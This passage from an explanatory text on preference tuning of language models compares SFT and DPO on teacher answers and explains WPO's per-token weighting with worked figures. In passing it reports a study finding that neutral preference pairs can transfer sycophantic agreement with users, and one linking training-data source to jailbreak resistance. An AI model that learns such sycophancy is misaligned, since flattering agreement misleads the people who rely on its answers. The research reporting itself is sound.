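*Olmo 3* (2025) reports using the same recipe on a larger scale. SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B made the model worse, while DPO that preferred those answers to Qwen3-0.6B's brought strong gains. But the recipe doesn't always transfer. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from two Qwen3 models raised Qwen2-1.5B's average score by about 0.2 points, compared with 3.2 for an existing preference dataset.

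Training on other models' answers can also have side effects that benchmark averages miss. *More is Less* (2025) reports that DPO on a model's own answers made it more resistant to jailbreaks than DPO on a stronger model's answers, although general task scores were about equal. When the answers came from a mix of models, the training loss fell quickly but safety was poor, perhaps because the model learned to tell the sources apart by superficial features. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that preference pairs can pass on a tendency to agree with the user even when their content is neutral.

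### Imitating a stronger teacher

Sharma and colleagues asked in 2024 whether preference tuning was needed when a strong model was available to write answers. Many open models at the time went through SFT on GPT-3.5's answers and then DPO with GPT-4 as the judge. The DPO stage often added more than 10 points on AlpacaEval. But GPT-4 is better than GPT-3.5, so the second stage also brought in a better source of knowledge.

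When Sharma and colleagues ran SFT on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, the result matched or beat the two-stage pipeline for every base model they tried. When the pipeline started with GPT-4's answers, DPO added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude as both teacher and judge. GPT-4 or Claude also judged the final models, which should have favoured DPO.

Later work limits this result to models that can still gain from imitation. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, DPO with chosen answers from the 3B Qwen model helped Tülu more than SFT on answers from the 72B one. Tülu had already been fine-tuned on answers from people and GPT-4o, so it had less left to learn by imitation. Sharma and colleagues warned against extending their finding to human feedback, since people often find it easier to recognise an excellent answer than to write one.

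### Giving more weight to answers the model might write

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, tested the sampling view without generating any new answers. Their method, Weighted Preference Optimization, keeps other models' pairs but gives more weight to those that the current model is likely to write:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{WPO}}=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)\big)\big].$$

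The reasoning is that a model sampling two answers independently would produce a given pair at a rate proportional to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. For long answers that product is tiny and varies enormously, so WPO uses an average per token:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\left(\frac1{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of a token that the model samples itself, which keeps the weight of its own answers near 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at every position. The denominator is 0.46, and a typical long sample gets a weight of about 0.89. An answer that always used the rarest token would get 0.22. Training treats the weights as constants, so the model can't lower its loss by changing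 them.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, WPO raised the length-corrected win rate from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral 7B, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over five runs. It also improved IPO, from 25.0% to 29.4%. The answers and labels were the same with and without the weights, so neither better answers nor a better judge can explain the improvement. This is good evidence that the match between the data and the policy matters.

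Most of WPO's benefit came from the weights on rejected answers. Weighting pairs only by the probability of the rejected answer worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting only by the probability of the chosen answer usually did worse than DPO. Pan and colleagues also found a gain from on-policy rejected answers. But WPO's weights also soften the penalty on improbable answers, a penalty that Ren and Sutherland found harmful, so WPO may work partly by avoiding that harm and only partly by imitating on-policy sampling.

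WPO's weights are also not a correct statistical adjustment. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a proper correction divides a response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that wrote it. WPO leaves out the division but still consistently improved on DPO in that paper's experiments.

Zhou and colleagues found that WPO worked better for Llama-3 on its own answers than on other models' answers, but slightly worse for Mistral. They attribute the Mistral result to the lower quality of its samples. That result matches Sun and colleagues' first round with Zephyr, which is also a fine-tuned Mistral. Mixing five of the model's own answers with one from GPT-4 Turbo gave both models their best AlpacaEval scores, 42.0% for Mistral and 45.8% for Llama-3. GPT-4 Turbo also labelled those pairs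 and judges AlpacaEval, which probably inflates the gain.

### What a model can't sample

On-policy training can reinforce a good answer only if the model sometimes writes one, so online SFT and GRPO provide no training signal on a problem when every sample fails. A better judge doesn't help, because it can only choose among the sampled answers.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers ranked by true reward. A teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and a student's on the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers. For the other, they label 500,000 pairs of the student's answers by true reward, fit a reward model and compute the best policy under a KL penalty. The reward-model policy improves on the student but stays well below the imitation policy, even with labels from the true reward, because the student's pairs contain almost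 no excellent answers. A weaker penalty would let the policy move further, but it would then depend on the reward model's estimates for answers nearly absent from the data.

This seems to conflict with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh samples help most when good answers are unlikely under the reference model. But in their length tasks, the model could approach the goal in stages. A model that has never seen a fact or a proof technique may not be able to reach it gradually.

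A model can learn from other models' answers what its own answers lack, and its own answers then become useful for training. Zephyr's win rate was 19.2% after two rounds on its own answers, but 33.3% when the first round used other models' answers and the second used its own.
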